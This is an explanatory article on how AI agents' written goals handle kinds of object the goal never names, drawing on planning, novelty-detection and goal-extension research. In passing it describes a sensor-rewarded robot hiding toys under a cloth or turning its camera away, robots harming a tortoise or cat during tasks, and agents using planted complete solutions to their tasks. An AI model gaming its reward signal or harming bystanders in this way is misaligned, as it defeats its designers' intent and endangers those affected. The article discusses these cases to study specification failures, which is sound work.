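# What an agent should do with kinds of object its goal never mentions

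## Goals written for named kinds of object, and what they say about a kind they do not name

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. People often state these goals in terms of objects and the relations between them, such as "put every toy in the box", "do not knock over a vase" or "report where the injured people are". Each of these goals names only a few kinds of object, so an agent working in a kitchen, in a warehouse or on a street will eventually meet a kind its goal never mentions. For example, a tidying robot might find a tortoise on the carpet. What the robot does next depends on how its designers wrote the goal, and is often something nobody chose.

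### Objects, kinds and relations

An agent's specification is its written goal, which may be a formula, a reward function or a set of constraints. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (complete descriptions of the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number for each state. The best behavior maximizes the expected total reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write the reward as a weighted sum, in which the amount of each feature that a course of action produces is multiplied by a weight and the results are added. A feature left out of the sum has, in effect, a weight of zero.

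In the plain version of this setting, a state is a single item with no parts. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, build the state from objects instead. The designer first lists the classes, or kinds, of object and the properties of each kind, such as position. Each object is an instance of one kind. An object's state is the values of all its properties, and the world's state is the states of all the objects together. A relation is a yes-or-no function of two objects, such as whether one touches the other, and the designer defines it once for a pair of kinds. Their worked example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with four kinds (taxi, passenger, destination, wall), 26 wall objects and five relations. Because the rules apply to kinds, an agent that has bumped into one wall can predict what will happen when it bumps into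 any of the other 25.

That saving is the main reason to describe a world by kinds. But the description is limited to a fixed list of kinds, properties and relations, called the object vocabulary, which has no kind for a dog that wanders onto the taxi's grid.

A relational goal is stated as relations between objects. *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) shows how to turn one into a reward. The goal is a set of facts, and a goal state is any state in which all of them hold. Actions in goal states get a reward of zero and actions in all other states get a negative reward, so the agent does best by reaching a goal state quickly. No other fact about the state affects the reward.

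Real goals of this sort can be very short. BEHAVIOR, a collection of 1,000 household activities for robots, defines each activity by a list of objects sorted by kind, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Its definition language resembles those used by automated planners but has no symbols for actions, so a definition specifies the end result and leaves the method open. In *putting_away_toys-0*, the objects are eight toy figures, two floors, two toy boxes, a table and the agent. The toys start on the floors of a living room and a dining room. The whole goal is that every toy figure must be inside a toy box. The goal doesn't mention the table, so a robot that tipped it over while putting all eight figures away would still satisfy the goal.

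Planning researchers know this and mostly treat it as a convenience. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization*, define a goal as values for some properties of some objects, and add that all the others "may have any value". The literal reading is to score outcomes this way, adding nothing for what the specification leaves out.

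### One more toy, an odd toy, a tortoise

An object can surprise the agent because it is another member of a known kind, has a property nobody listed, or belongs to a kind nobody listed.

One more object of a kind the goal names is the easy case. A ninth toy figure under the sofa falls under "every toy figure" as soon as the robot finds it. The difficulty is getting the robot to look, which Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues solved for a search-and-rescue robot in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*. The robot has to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline. Partway along, it learns that the rooms off the corridor may hold injured people, and it receives a new goal of reporting where they are. Its database contains no injured people yet, and its planner can only make plans about objects in the database.

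Their remedy is the open world quantified goal. For the rescue task its parts are:

- a kind to range over (zones) and a kind to look for in each one (humans)
- a condition that marks the search of a zone as complete (the robot has looked for a human there)
- the facts that must hold of a find (the human has an injury and is in the zone)
- the goal proper (report the human), with a reward of 100 that the robot may forgo if the cost is too high

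When the robot detects a doorway, the planner adds a room to its map, with a placeholder victim inside. It plans as though the victim were real, which can make the room worth entering, and deletes the placeholder once the robot has looked.

Talamadupula and colleagues ran the robot 16 times past three rooms. One room held a green box that stood for a victim, another held a blue box that stood for a healthy person, and the third was empty. In runs with the longer of two deadlines, the robot entered all three rooms and reported the green box, except in the two runs where reporting was optional and carried no reward. It never reported the blue box, because reporting a healthy person earned no reward.

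The blue box shows the limit of the method. The robot was correct to pass over a healthy person because a designer had listed the kind "human" and the property "injured" beforehand and had decided that only injured humans count. A trapped dog would also earn the robot nothing, though nobody had decided that it shouldn't. The robot might not even detect the dog, because it cannot watch for everything and dogs are not on the planner's list of things for the sensors to monitor. Babaian and Schmolze, in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, offer a richer language called PSIPLAN, in which a warehouse robot can represent "no box holds fragile goods, except possibly these two" without a list of all the boxes. When a new box arrives, the program adds an exception for it, but the new object still has to be a box.

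A known kind of object with a new property is more awkward. Suppose one of the eight toy figures is wet with paint. The goal covers it, so the robot puts it in the box on top of the others. The formula has worked as designed, but its writer was thinking of dry toys, and the result is bad. In the scheme of Diuk and colleagues, an object's state consists of its listed properties, so if wetness is not listed, a wet toy and a dry one in the same place are in the same state.

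The goal has no term for a clockwork tortoise. A new kind is a category absent from the object vocabulary, so whether something is new depends on the vocabulary as much as on the thing. In BEHAVIOR's *Task 7*, a robot must put all the toys in a child's room into the toy box, and the task defines "all the toys" as three board games, two jigsaw puzzles and a tennis ball. The tennis ball is a toy because it is on the list. In *putting_away_toys-0*, the only toys are toy figures, so the same ball could stay on the floor. The boundaries are also unclear, since the tortoise might count as one more toy, as a toy with an odd property (it walks), or as something new.

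### The assumption that the list is complete

Much of this draws on a convention from databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, starts from an airline that records its flights. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader concludes that it does not. Nobody records the connections that flights do not make, which would far outnumber the ones they do. Reiter turned this convention into a rule, the closed-world assumption, which treats as false whatever cannot be proved true. He acknowledged that the rule presumes total knowledge of the subject. It can also produce contradictions. Suppose a robot knows that the lump on the carpet is either a toy or a vase but cannot prove which. Under the rule, the lump is neither, which contradicts what the robot knows.

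The closed-world assumption is about facts. *Unifying Logic and Probability* uses the term "domain closure" for a stronger assumption about what exists, namely that the only objects are the ones the language has terms for. A robot that makes only the closed-world assumption can still allow for an unnamed object in the next room, but a robot that assumes domain closure cannot.

Programs often make both assumptions at once, even programs meant for unfamiliar places. *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot that enters a home with an empty list of objects and adds apples, tables and boxes as its camera finds them. To check whether it has reached its goal, the robot assumes that its list is complete and that any fact it could express about the listed objects is false unless it already believes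 it. This does little harm when the goal is "some apple is in some box", because an empty list fails the check and the robot goes exploring. But "every toy is in a box" is true of an empty list, so the robot would declare success before taking a step. The rescue robot's condition that it must have looked in each room prevents this error.

Dropping domain closure lets a model allow for unknown individuals, but it does not add new kinds. *Unifying Logic and Probability* presents models that spread probability over worlds with different numbers of objects. One example, about burglar alarms and earthquakes, has up to three fault regions and up to four houses in each. This gives 317,680,374 possible worlds, all containing only regions and houses. Chitnis and colleagues call a domain "open" when the agent does not know which objects exist, but the set of types and their properties is still known.

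The more recent *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) opens up the list of kinds too. A language model takes a vague request, such as preparing the kitchen for a party, and proposes which objects it might involve. The plan can therefore include a kind that nobody listed in advance, but only as something to move. The resulting goal is a set of target objects with a destination for each, and Tang and colleagues write that such goals "do not constrain the locations of unrelated objects". The reward is 200 for each completed subgoal and another 200 for the whole task, minus penalties for travel, handling and impossible actions. A system like this may well be able to identify a tortoise, but its reward has no term for one.

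### The tidying robot

The effect of that missing number is easy to work out in a small case. A tidying robot has one toy left to put away. Its reward is 2 for a toy in the box, −0.1 for each step and −10 for a broken vase. The short route takes 6 steps and a detour takes 10. A tortoise, which the specification never mentions, is on the short route, and the robot can only get past by shoving it aside.

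On the literal reading, the short route scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the detour scores 2 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the robot shoves the tortoise. If a vase stood in the same spot and the shove would break it, the short route would score 1.4 − 10 = −8.6 and the robot would take the detour. Even a small penalty for disturbing the tortoise, anything above 0.4, would also make the robot take the detour.

The reward in this example is a sum over named kinds, so leaving the tortoise out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The robot will therefore accept any amount of harm to the tortoise to gain a tenth of a point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result about proxy rewards, where the proxy is the reward the designer wrote down, as opposed to the true reward the designer wants. Suppose the proxy depends on only some of the attributes people care about and always rises when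 one of those rises. If optimizing it settles on some final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. The result depends on the attributes competing for shared resources, so that an agent can take from the omitted ones to increase the named ones. The robot and the tortoise compete in this way when they need the same strip of carpet, but a tortoise asleep behind the sofa is not harmed by having a weight of zero.

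### Other ways of writing the same goal

A designer might try to close the gap with a broader goal, such as "everything on the floor goes in the box". If each thing in the box earns 2, the tortoise is now worth as much as a toy, so the robot would put it in the box too. But at the start of *putting_away_toys-0*, the things on the living-room floor also include one of the toy boxes and the agent. A robot that took "everything" literally would have to put both that toy box and itself into a toy box. People who say "everything" rely on the listener to know what they do not mean, but a formula has to state those exceptions.

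The robot also has to work out what it is looking at, and its classifier may only have labels for known kinds. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the closed set assumption, machine learning's counterpart of a complete list, under which a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs works as if no other classes exist. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested an object detector with labels for 20 known kinds on 15,704 objects of other kinds. The detector placed a box closely enough around 67.3% of them and gave every one of those a known label, since it had no others. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

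If the classifier calls the tortoise a toy, boxing it earns 2. The robot can pick it up on the way and finish with 2 + 2 − 0.6 = 3.4, if the pickup takes no extra steps. If the classifier calls it a vase, the robot takes the detour and appears considerate. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a detector may also ignore an unknown object because no label scores above its threshold. The robot then treats the tortoise as bare carpet and drives into it without comparing any options.

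A classifier may be confident even about kinds of object that are not on its list. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three sets of plankton images. They were right about known kinds 96 to 98% of the time, but they were also more than 90% confident on 28%, 38.5% and 50.4% of the images of unlisted kinds. Each unlisted kind was mostly mistaken for one or a few particular known kinds. Plankton are not household objects, but if the pattern carries over, a given robot will tend to make the same mistake about every tortoise. It might box them all as toys, or it might steer round them all as vases and seem careful until it boxed some other unlisted object that looked more like a toy.

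With a learned reward, a program computes a number from sensor readings, so nobody writes down values like the 2 and the 10 for each kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how this fails when an input is unlike anything in training, such as lava in their example. The perception system produces a meaningless classification, and the reward computed from it is arbitrary. If the reward for shoving the tortoise is x, the short route scores 1.4 + x, and the robot shoves the tortoise whenever x is above −0.4. If x is as likely to be positive as negative, that happens at least half of the time. If x is 3, the robot also has an incentive to seek out tortoises to shove.

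Some learning methods encourage contact by design. The algorithm of Diuk and colleagues assumes that any move whose result it cannot yet predict leads to an imaginary state of maximum reward, which works well for exploring a maze. If a designer added a catch-all kind for unrecognized objects to such an agent's vocabulary, the agent would try to push the tortoise, at least until it had learned what happens.

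### What the robot could do instead

Under the literal reading, the robot ignores the tortoise, which is the right policy for most unlisted things. A dropped receipt, a patch of sunlight and a ball of dust are also unlisted, and a robot that made the 10-step detour around each of them would lose 0.4 every time for no benefit. Ignoring new kinds is risky because a few of them matter, and the robot can't tell from the score which ones do.

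If there is a way round the tortoise, avoiding it protects it and lowers the robot's reward by 0.4. A 20-step detour would cancel the whole value of the toy, so if the detour is any longer, the robot does better to leave the toy on the floor. Avoidance is also suited only to cases where contact is the danger. A smoldering cloth on the carpet is also a new kind of object to this robot, but keeping clear of it is a poor response.

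To leave the tortoise undisturbed, the robot must do more than keep clear of it, because it can harm the animal without touching it, for instance by shutting the door between the tortoise and its water. Leaving it undisturbed is also harder to define, because tortoises move by themselves. A robot that tries to keep the room as it was may count the tortoise's walking as damage, or block its way to prevent the change.

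The robot could instead extend its goal by giving outcomes for the tortoise a value consistent with the old goal about toys and vases, but several values are consistent with it. The robot could treat the tortoise as a toy and put it in the box, or as a vase, which must not break but can stand on a high shelf. Zhang and colleagues argue for assigning unfamiliar objects to broader categories, because a system could infer from "animal", but not from "unknown", that a zebra may move on its own. With that category, the robot could infer that the tortoise might walk off the shelf, but not whether this household wants it carried back to its pen.

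Asking someone would settle that, but it takes up the person's time, and the toy stays out until they answer. It works only if somebody is there to answer and the robot recognizes that there is something to ask about, which requires some kind of novelty detector. For example, a robot whose classifier labels the tortoise a toy with 95% confidence would have no reason to ask.

Stopping needs the least knowledge. If the robot halts after three steps, it has lost 0.3 and the toy is still on the floor, which is a much smaller loss than a hurt animal. But a robot in a home encounters unlisted objects all day, and people soon switch off a robot that halts at each one, or disable the halting. Standing still can also be harmful, for example if the robot is blocking a doorway or holding a vase.

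## Noticing that an object is of a new kind

A robot can steer round a tortoise, ask about it or stop in front of it only if its program has flagged the tortoise as missing from its list of kinds. The program can do this when the tortoise looks unlike every known kind, or when the world stops behaving as the robot's model predicts.

### Looking unlike every known kind

Open-set recognition means sorting images into known kinds while rejecting the ones that belong to none of them. Many methods do this by distance. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and images of one kind tend to have similar features. For each known kind, the designer records the average of the features, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how they vary. The score of a new object with features x is its Mahalanobis distance from that kind:

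d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If even the nearest kind is further away than a chosen threshold, the program reports an unknown object.

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from a kind's average. Suppose the feature is length, toys average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and vases average 30 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A 20 cm tortoise is 5 standard deviations from the toys and 3.3 from the vases, so a threshold of 3 marks it as unknown. A 12 cm tortoise is only 1 standard deviation from the toys and passes as one of them. A threshold low enough to catch it would also reject about a third of the real toys, if their lengths follow a bell curve. Real networks use hundreds of features, but they fail in the same way when a new kind's features resemble those of a known one.

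*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to monitor vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Its score compares the features in the network's last layer with those from the training data, and it needs no examples of failure. The score flags unfamiliar situations in general, so a strange lamp might trigger it as well as a strange animal.

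In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) enabled a tabletop robot to detect objects by modeling the empty table instead of the known objects. They took 7,500 photographs of the table, pasted pictures of objects into them and trained a network to reproduce each scene without the objects. When a real object is on the table, the network's picture omits it, and the program draws a box where the picture and the photograph differ. Another network then names the contents of the box from about 43,000 nouns. The system's average precision, which measures both finding and naming objects, was 47.1%, or 59.0% when it was given a list of candidate names. On further test sets, including one with 48 unusual objects such as a karabiner, its accuracy reached 82.6%. The method depends on a background that stays the same, so it is poorly suited to surfaces that change, such as a living-room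 carpet.

### Behaving unlike the model's prediction

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that learns rules for predicting what its actions will do, then stops learning. When one rule fails n times in a row, the agent raises an alarm and starts learning again. Tests of several values led to the choice of n = 2, a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. A tidying robot might have a rule that driving forward moves it one step ahead. If a heavy tortoise blocks its way, the rule fails, but the robot raises the alarm only after pushing the tortoise twice.

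An agent that also predicts what it will see can raise the alarm before contact. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, work with agents that have a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the history so far. At each step the model forms a distribution over a compressed description of the state, z, using the history h and the current image x. The method compares this full estimate with three poorer ones: from the history alone, from the image alone, and from neither. It measures each gap by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With h₀ for an empty history, the program raises an alarm when

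KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The left side is the surprise, or how far the image moved the estimate from what the history predicted. With invented numbers, an ordinary step might have a surprise of 1 and gaps of 10 and 4 on the right. Since 1 is less than 10 − 4 = 6, nothing happens. If the lump on the carpet gets up and walks, the surprise might jump to 8, with gaps of 10 and 5, and 8 is greater than 10 − 5 = 5. The designer doesn't have to set a threshold, which would require guessing the size of surprises nobody has seen yet.

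Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simulated worlds and then changed the worlds. One was a small grid where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. They measured how well the surprise score separated changed steps from ordinary ones by its AUC, the chance that a random changed step scores higher than a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was about 0.99 when the controls worked backwards or the agent jumped to random places, and 0.94 when the door was broken or missing. It fell to 0.732 when lava was added, the only one of the five changes that put a new kind of object into the grid. Two rival methods did about as well on the lava (0.760 and 0.765). The full rule still raised its alarm promptly, on average 0.11 steps after the lava came into view. But no threshold seemed able to separate the lava steps from ordinary ones with a simpler score based on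 errors in the predicted picture.

A detector can also flag the wrong thing. In another test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, but their detector often flagged the back of a door instead. The agent had never seen that side because it had always walked through from left to right. Detection accuracy was 49%, and rose to 91% after the agent trained from both sides of the door.

An agent that relies on prediction error will not notice a new kind of object while it behaves as expected. For example, a model that classifies a sleeping tortoise as a stone will correctly predict that it stays where it is.

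### Where an added kind falls among other changes

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) formally classify the changes that can surprise an agent in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. They split an environment into a domain, which holds its kinds of object and its rules, and a scenario generator, which draws starting situations and defines the score. An R-transformation changes the domain, and a T-transformation changes the generator. The paper defines 30 R-transformations, grouped by whether they change the possible states, what agents can do, what happens suddenly, or what happens gradually.

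The R-transformation ADDTYPE adds a new kind of object, such as the tortoise. It belongs to the group of transformations that change the possible states. ADDFUNCTION, in the same group, adds a property or relation, such as the toy being wet with paint. A ninth toy figure needs neither transformation, and Molineaux and colleagues explicitly exclude such "instance" novelty from their category of new objects.

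That category is one of eight they took from a research program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, and turned into formal tests:

| Category | What is new | Example for the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | a thing without goals | a clockwork tortoise |
| Agents | a thing with goals | a live tortoise |
| Actions | what another agent does | the dog starts carrying toys away |
| Relations | a fixed relation between things | toys now come tied in pairs |
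| Interactions | how behavior affects several things | a dropped toy now breaks the one below |
| Environments | a condition tied to no single thing | the lights go out |
| Goals | another agent's purpose | a child who used to help now hides toys |
| Events | a change that no agent chose | the lid of the box falls shut |

A tortoise counts as an agent if its behavior is goal-directed and as an object otherwise. Molineaux and colleagues expect researchers to disagree about where the boundary between objects and agents lies.

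Their definitions differ in two ways from what the tidying robot needs. First, they compare two versions of an environment, so a tortoise that has lived in the house for thirty years doesn't count as new, even if the robot has no word for it. Second, they count a new kind only if it affects how the world works or the score. This excludes irrelevant clutter, but because the score is the written one, it can also exclude an object the household treasures.

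### Describing the object in known terms

Once something has flagged the tortoise, the robot can try to describe it by properties it already knows, which is called characterization. The survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) describes an early version by Lampert and colleagues, in which a program could recognize a zebra from attributes such as "striped" and "four-legged" without having seen a picture of one. The tidying robot needs to know whether the thing moves, whether it is alive and whether it can break, but it doesn't need to know its name.

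Some of these properties are harder to check than others. The robot can wait to see whether the object moves, but if each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, four steps add up to the same penalty as the detour. Movement doesn't settle whether the tortoise is alive, because a clockwork tortoise also walks. The robot can't be sure that something is breakable without breaking it, so it has to guess from the object's appearance, using the same features that may have led it to misjudge the kind.

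Experiments with language-model agents suggest that working out what has changed can be harder than noticing that something has. For *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used tasks that agents solve by typing commands. They found an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that a folder allows writing, and made it false without telling the agent. Another model then judged how far each attempt got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 worked out what had changed in 78.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%, and they revised their plans in 77.5% and 47.1%. When Singh and colleagues told the models the exact change beforehand, seven models regained on average 71.7% of the success they had lost. The changes were to files and tools, and physical objects may well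 be harder to diagnose because they don't produce error messages.

### Nine true alarms and a hundred false ones

New kinds of object that matter are rare, so most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a robot encounters 10,000 objects, 10 of which are of new kinds. Its detector flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,990), so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

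The robot should respond to such an alarm if responding gives up less than the expected harm from carrying on. Suppose that shoving an object of a new kind does as much harm as breaking a vase, which is 10. After an alarm, the expected harm from carrying on is about 0.083 × 10 = 0.83. A detour gives up only 0.4, so the robot should take it every time. If there is no detour, the alternative is to leave the toy on the floor, which gives up the 1.4 that the short route earns. That is more than 0.83, so the robot should carry on, although leaving the toy would clearly be right if it knew that a tortoise was there.

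The detour passes this test only because every new kind in the example is as valuable as a vase. If fewer than about half were, and the rest were things like receipts and dust, the expected harm would drop below 0.4 and the detour wouldn't be worth it either.

Some detectors have false-alarm rates higher than 1%. The KL method of Zollicoffer and colleagues stayed at or below 1% in every unchanged world they tried, but an older method, RIQN, had rates between 17% and 43% in four Atari video games. At 17%, the 10,000 encounters would produce about 1,700 false alarms and the same 9 true ones.

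A quick second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, a second look would leave about 8 true alarms and 1 false one. In practice, the gain is smaller because a shadow that causes one false alarm will often cause another, though a view from another angle or a different type of sensor should recover some of it. It makes sense for the robot to slow down and look again after every alarm, and to ask a question or halt only if the second look confirms the alarm.

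All of this assumes that the designer knows the error rates, which can change with the surroundings. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a robot monitor with upper bounds on its missed detections and false alarms. On tasks unlike those in its training, the bounds still held in up to 86% of runs, while those of the methods it was compared with held in at most 21%.

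### Objects that raise no alarm

A detector gives no warning when it mistakes a new kind of object for a known one that looks similar, as when Zhang and colleagues' detector labeled trucks as cars. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) presents a detector that groups known kinds by meaning. It marked a goat and a bed as unknown where other detectors had labeled them a cow and a sofa, but it wrongly reported unknown objects in other images.

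Preprocessing can also remove an object before it reaches any detector. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) presents OCCAM, a method that draws boxes around the objects in a video game and blacks out everything else before the agent receives the picture. This keeps agents from relying on irrelevant details. In Pong, an agent trained on full pictures scored 21 in the normal game but lost by about 4 when the opponent stood still while the ball was moving away from it. An agent trained on masked pictures still scored 20 in the altered game.

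The program that draws the boxes determines whether an unlisted object survives the mask. If the program reacts to any movement, the mask would keep a walking tortoise but black out a sleeping one. Blüml and colleagues take their boxes from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which has a fixed list of objects for each game and finds them by their preset colors and positions, or by reading the game's memory. An object not on the list would get no box, so the mask would remove it. Even if the tortoise had a box, some versions of OCCAM would not preserve its identity. One version turns every object into a plain white rectangle, and two others need to know the object's class.

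This filtering can remove information that an agent later needs, as in the game Riverraid. The player flies along a river, which the masks remove as background. Masked agents did about as well as the agent with full pictures, roughly 8,000 points each, because the river's course never changed and they could learn it by playing. When Blüml and colleagues changed the course, the agent with full pictures still scored 6,689, while the masked agents fell below 3,000.

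### Recognized, but with no settled value

A robot can recognize a tortoise and still have no value for it, like the planner of Tang and colleagues, so better vision will not remove the problem. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can recognize far more kinds than any goal names. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore drops the usual test of whether a kind is on a list. It counts a kind as unrecognized only if the similarity between the image and the kind's name does not exceed a threshold set for each model. A good model would recognize a tortoise by this test, so a detector of unfamiliar objects would not flag it, although the goal still doesn't cover tortoises. Conversely, a model may fail to recognize a crumpled piece of wrapping paper that the robot can simply push aside.

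The robot could compare the name of each object it recognizes with the words in its goal. This would flag the tortoise, but also every receipt, sock and chair leg in the house, so the robot would still have to work out which of them matter.

Robots run by current models often fail at that point. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put twelve vision-language models in control of a simulated arm and gave them instructions that were dangerous in the scene, such as closing a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra called this risky when asked, but when it controlled the arm, it hit the cat despite planning to avoid it.

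Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 episodes that ended in harm by what the models wrote about their actions. In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26.2%, it mentioned them, often just as a place to put something down, but showed no sign of seeing a danger. It saw a danger and went ahead in 16.3%, and misread the scene in 8.7%. The models wrote these comments after choosing their actions, so a model that didn't mention the victim or hazard may still have noticed it. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% of episodes, which suggests that some models knew what was there but had not considered what it meant.

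Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap in text by planting complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. In over 90% of attempts at one set of everyday computer tasks, the agents saw a help page describing a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in under 7% of attempts. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, so the figures could overstate the inattention. On another set of tasks, more reasoning raised one model's rate of using the solution from 11% to 37% of attempts.

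To detect that its goal doesn't settle the value of a new object, such as a tortoise, an agent could work out several reasonable ways of extending the goal to that object and check whether they lead to different actions. This is a more direct test than checking whether the object looks unfamiliar or a prediction has failed, since neither of those measures how unsettled the object's value is.

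## Extending the goal to the new kind

A goal extension is a rule that assigns a value to outcomes involving a new kind of object and matches the old goal on the old cases. The literal reading is one such rule, but there are many others, so the robot needs a way to choose between them.

### Translating the new model into the old one

The robot could translate each situation involving the tortoise into one it already knows how to score. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, works out such a method for agents that replace their model of the world with a better one. The agent's utility function gives a number to each state of the old model, but those states may not exist in the new one. For example, an agent might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, in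 which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

De Blanc's solution is a translation, φ, that gives each state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states o of the old one. The value of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U(φ(s)) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o), summed over all old states o

De Blanc finds φ by measuring how well the two models can simulate each other. A program translates a state of the new model into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same check in the opposite direction and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. It then adjusts the translations to minimize the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.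 Renaming the states makes no difference, because only their behavior counts.

The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best translation matched the two ends to the old ends and the places next to them to the old inner places. It matched the middle place to one old inner place with probability 0.503 and to the other with probability 0.496. Under this translation the right end has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

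The example works partly because the goal is at an end of the corridor, where the translation is nearly certain. If the goal had been the second place from the left, the new middle place would have had a utility of 0.503, though nobody had decided that it was half as good. The middle place, which is the only new thing in the corridor, is also where the translation loses the most information. When it is translated into the old model and back, it has a probability of only 0.276 of staying the same, and is more likely to end up as one of its neighbors.

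A new kind of object makes this worse, because φ must map everything into the old model. The tortoise's value is an average of values the robot already had, so nothing that happens to it can be rated worse than the worst old outcome. Suppose the old model contains only carpet, toys and vases. A shoved tortoise slides and does not shatter, so the translation would treat it mostly as a toy, and shoving a toy carries no penalty. If the translation gave "broken vase" a weight of w, the penalty for the shove would be 10w, and the robot would take the detour whenever w was above 0.04. But w depends on how much a tortoise behaves like a vase, which has little to do with how much the household would mind the shove.

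The tortoise also walks, which no toy or vase in the old model does. KL divergence is infinite if one model allows something that the other rules out, so the program could keep the mismatch finite only by spreading the tortoise's position across several old states. The program would still return a number, and nobody would know the fit was poor unless they checked the mismatch. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a starting point for work on the question.

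### Rewarding sensor readings instead

A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings. Learning about tortoises doesn't change which camera images a robot could receive, so a goal defined over those images still applies. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which tries to maximize the numbers it receives through a reward channel.

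De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the readings are only a proxy for that. The agent may also try to manipulate the system that produces the readings. If the tidying robot were rewarded for images of a clear carpet, it could throw a carpet-colored cloth over the toys and the tortoise, or turn its camera to an empty corner.

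This approach also doesn't determine how much the tortoise is worth, because a person or a learned program still has to assign a number to images that contain one.

### Carbon-13 and the limits of the old goal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, argues that no formula can solve the problem from the old goal alone. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes model splintering as the breakdown of the concepts that a goal depends on. Other ideas can survive such a breakdown. For example, physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, without having to discard all of their earlier physics.

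Armstrong's simplest case is an agent that makes diamonds. The only carbon it met in training was carbon-12, the common form. It learned that carbon-12 is good when arranged as diamond and bad in any other arrangement, and that other elements are bad. Then it gains access to some carbon-13, whose atoms are slightly heavier. Its training fits both the rule that diamond made of any carbon is good and the rule that only carbon-12 diamond is good. Armstrong concludes that there is no answer to what this agent should do with carbon-13, and that any method that gives one relies on a hidden extra assumption.

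De Blanc's method would give an answer by finding the match that lets each model best simulate the other. Carbon-13 forms the same bonds as carbon-12, so that could mean matching a carbon-13 diamond with a carbon-12 diamond. The method implicitly assumes that things that behave alike are equally valuable, which suits a jeweler but not a laboratory that needs diamonds free of carbon-13.

Some extensions may still be better than others, but the argument shows that evidence for preferring one has to come from outside the old goal and its training examples. Armstrong suggests three places to look: a larger goal that the diamonds serve, the agent's other goals, and preferences about how its goals should be extended.

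### Refactoring and splintering

In Armstrong's formal version of the argument, a model consists of features, environments and probabilities. The features are what the model can describe, such as whether the toy is in the box. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model allows, and the probabilities let the agent predict some features from others. A better model may have more features, more environments or more accurate probabilities. It comes with a map, q, from some of the new environments to the old environments that they correspond to. If R is the old reward, a refactoring is a new reward R\* such that

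R\*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. The reward splinters if there is no single natural refactoring.

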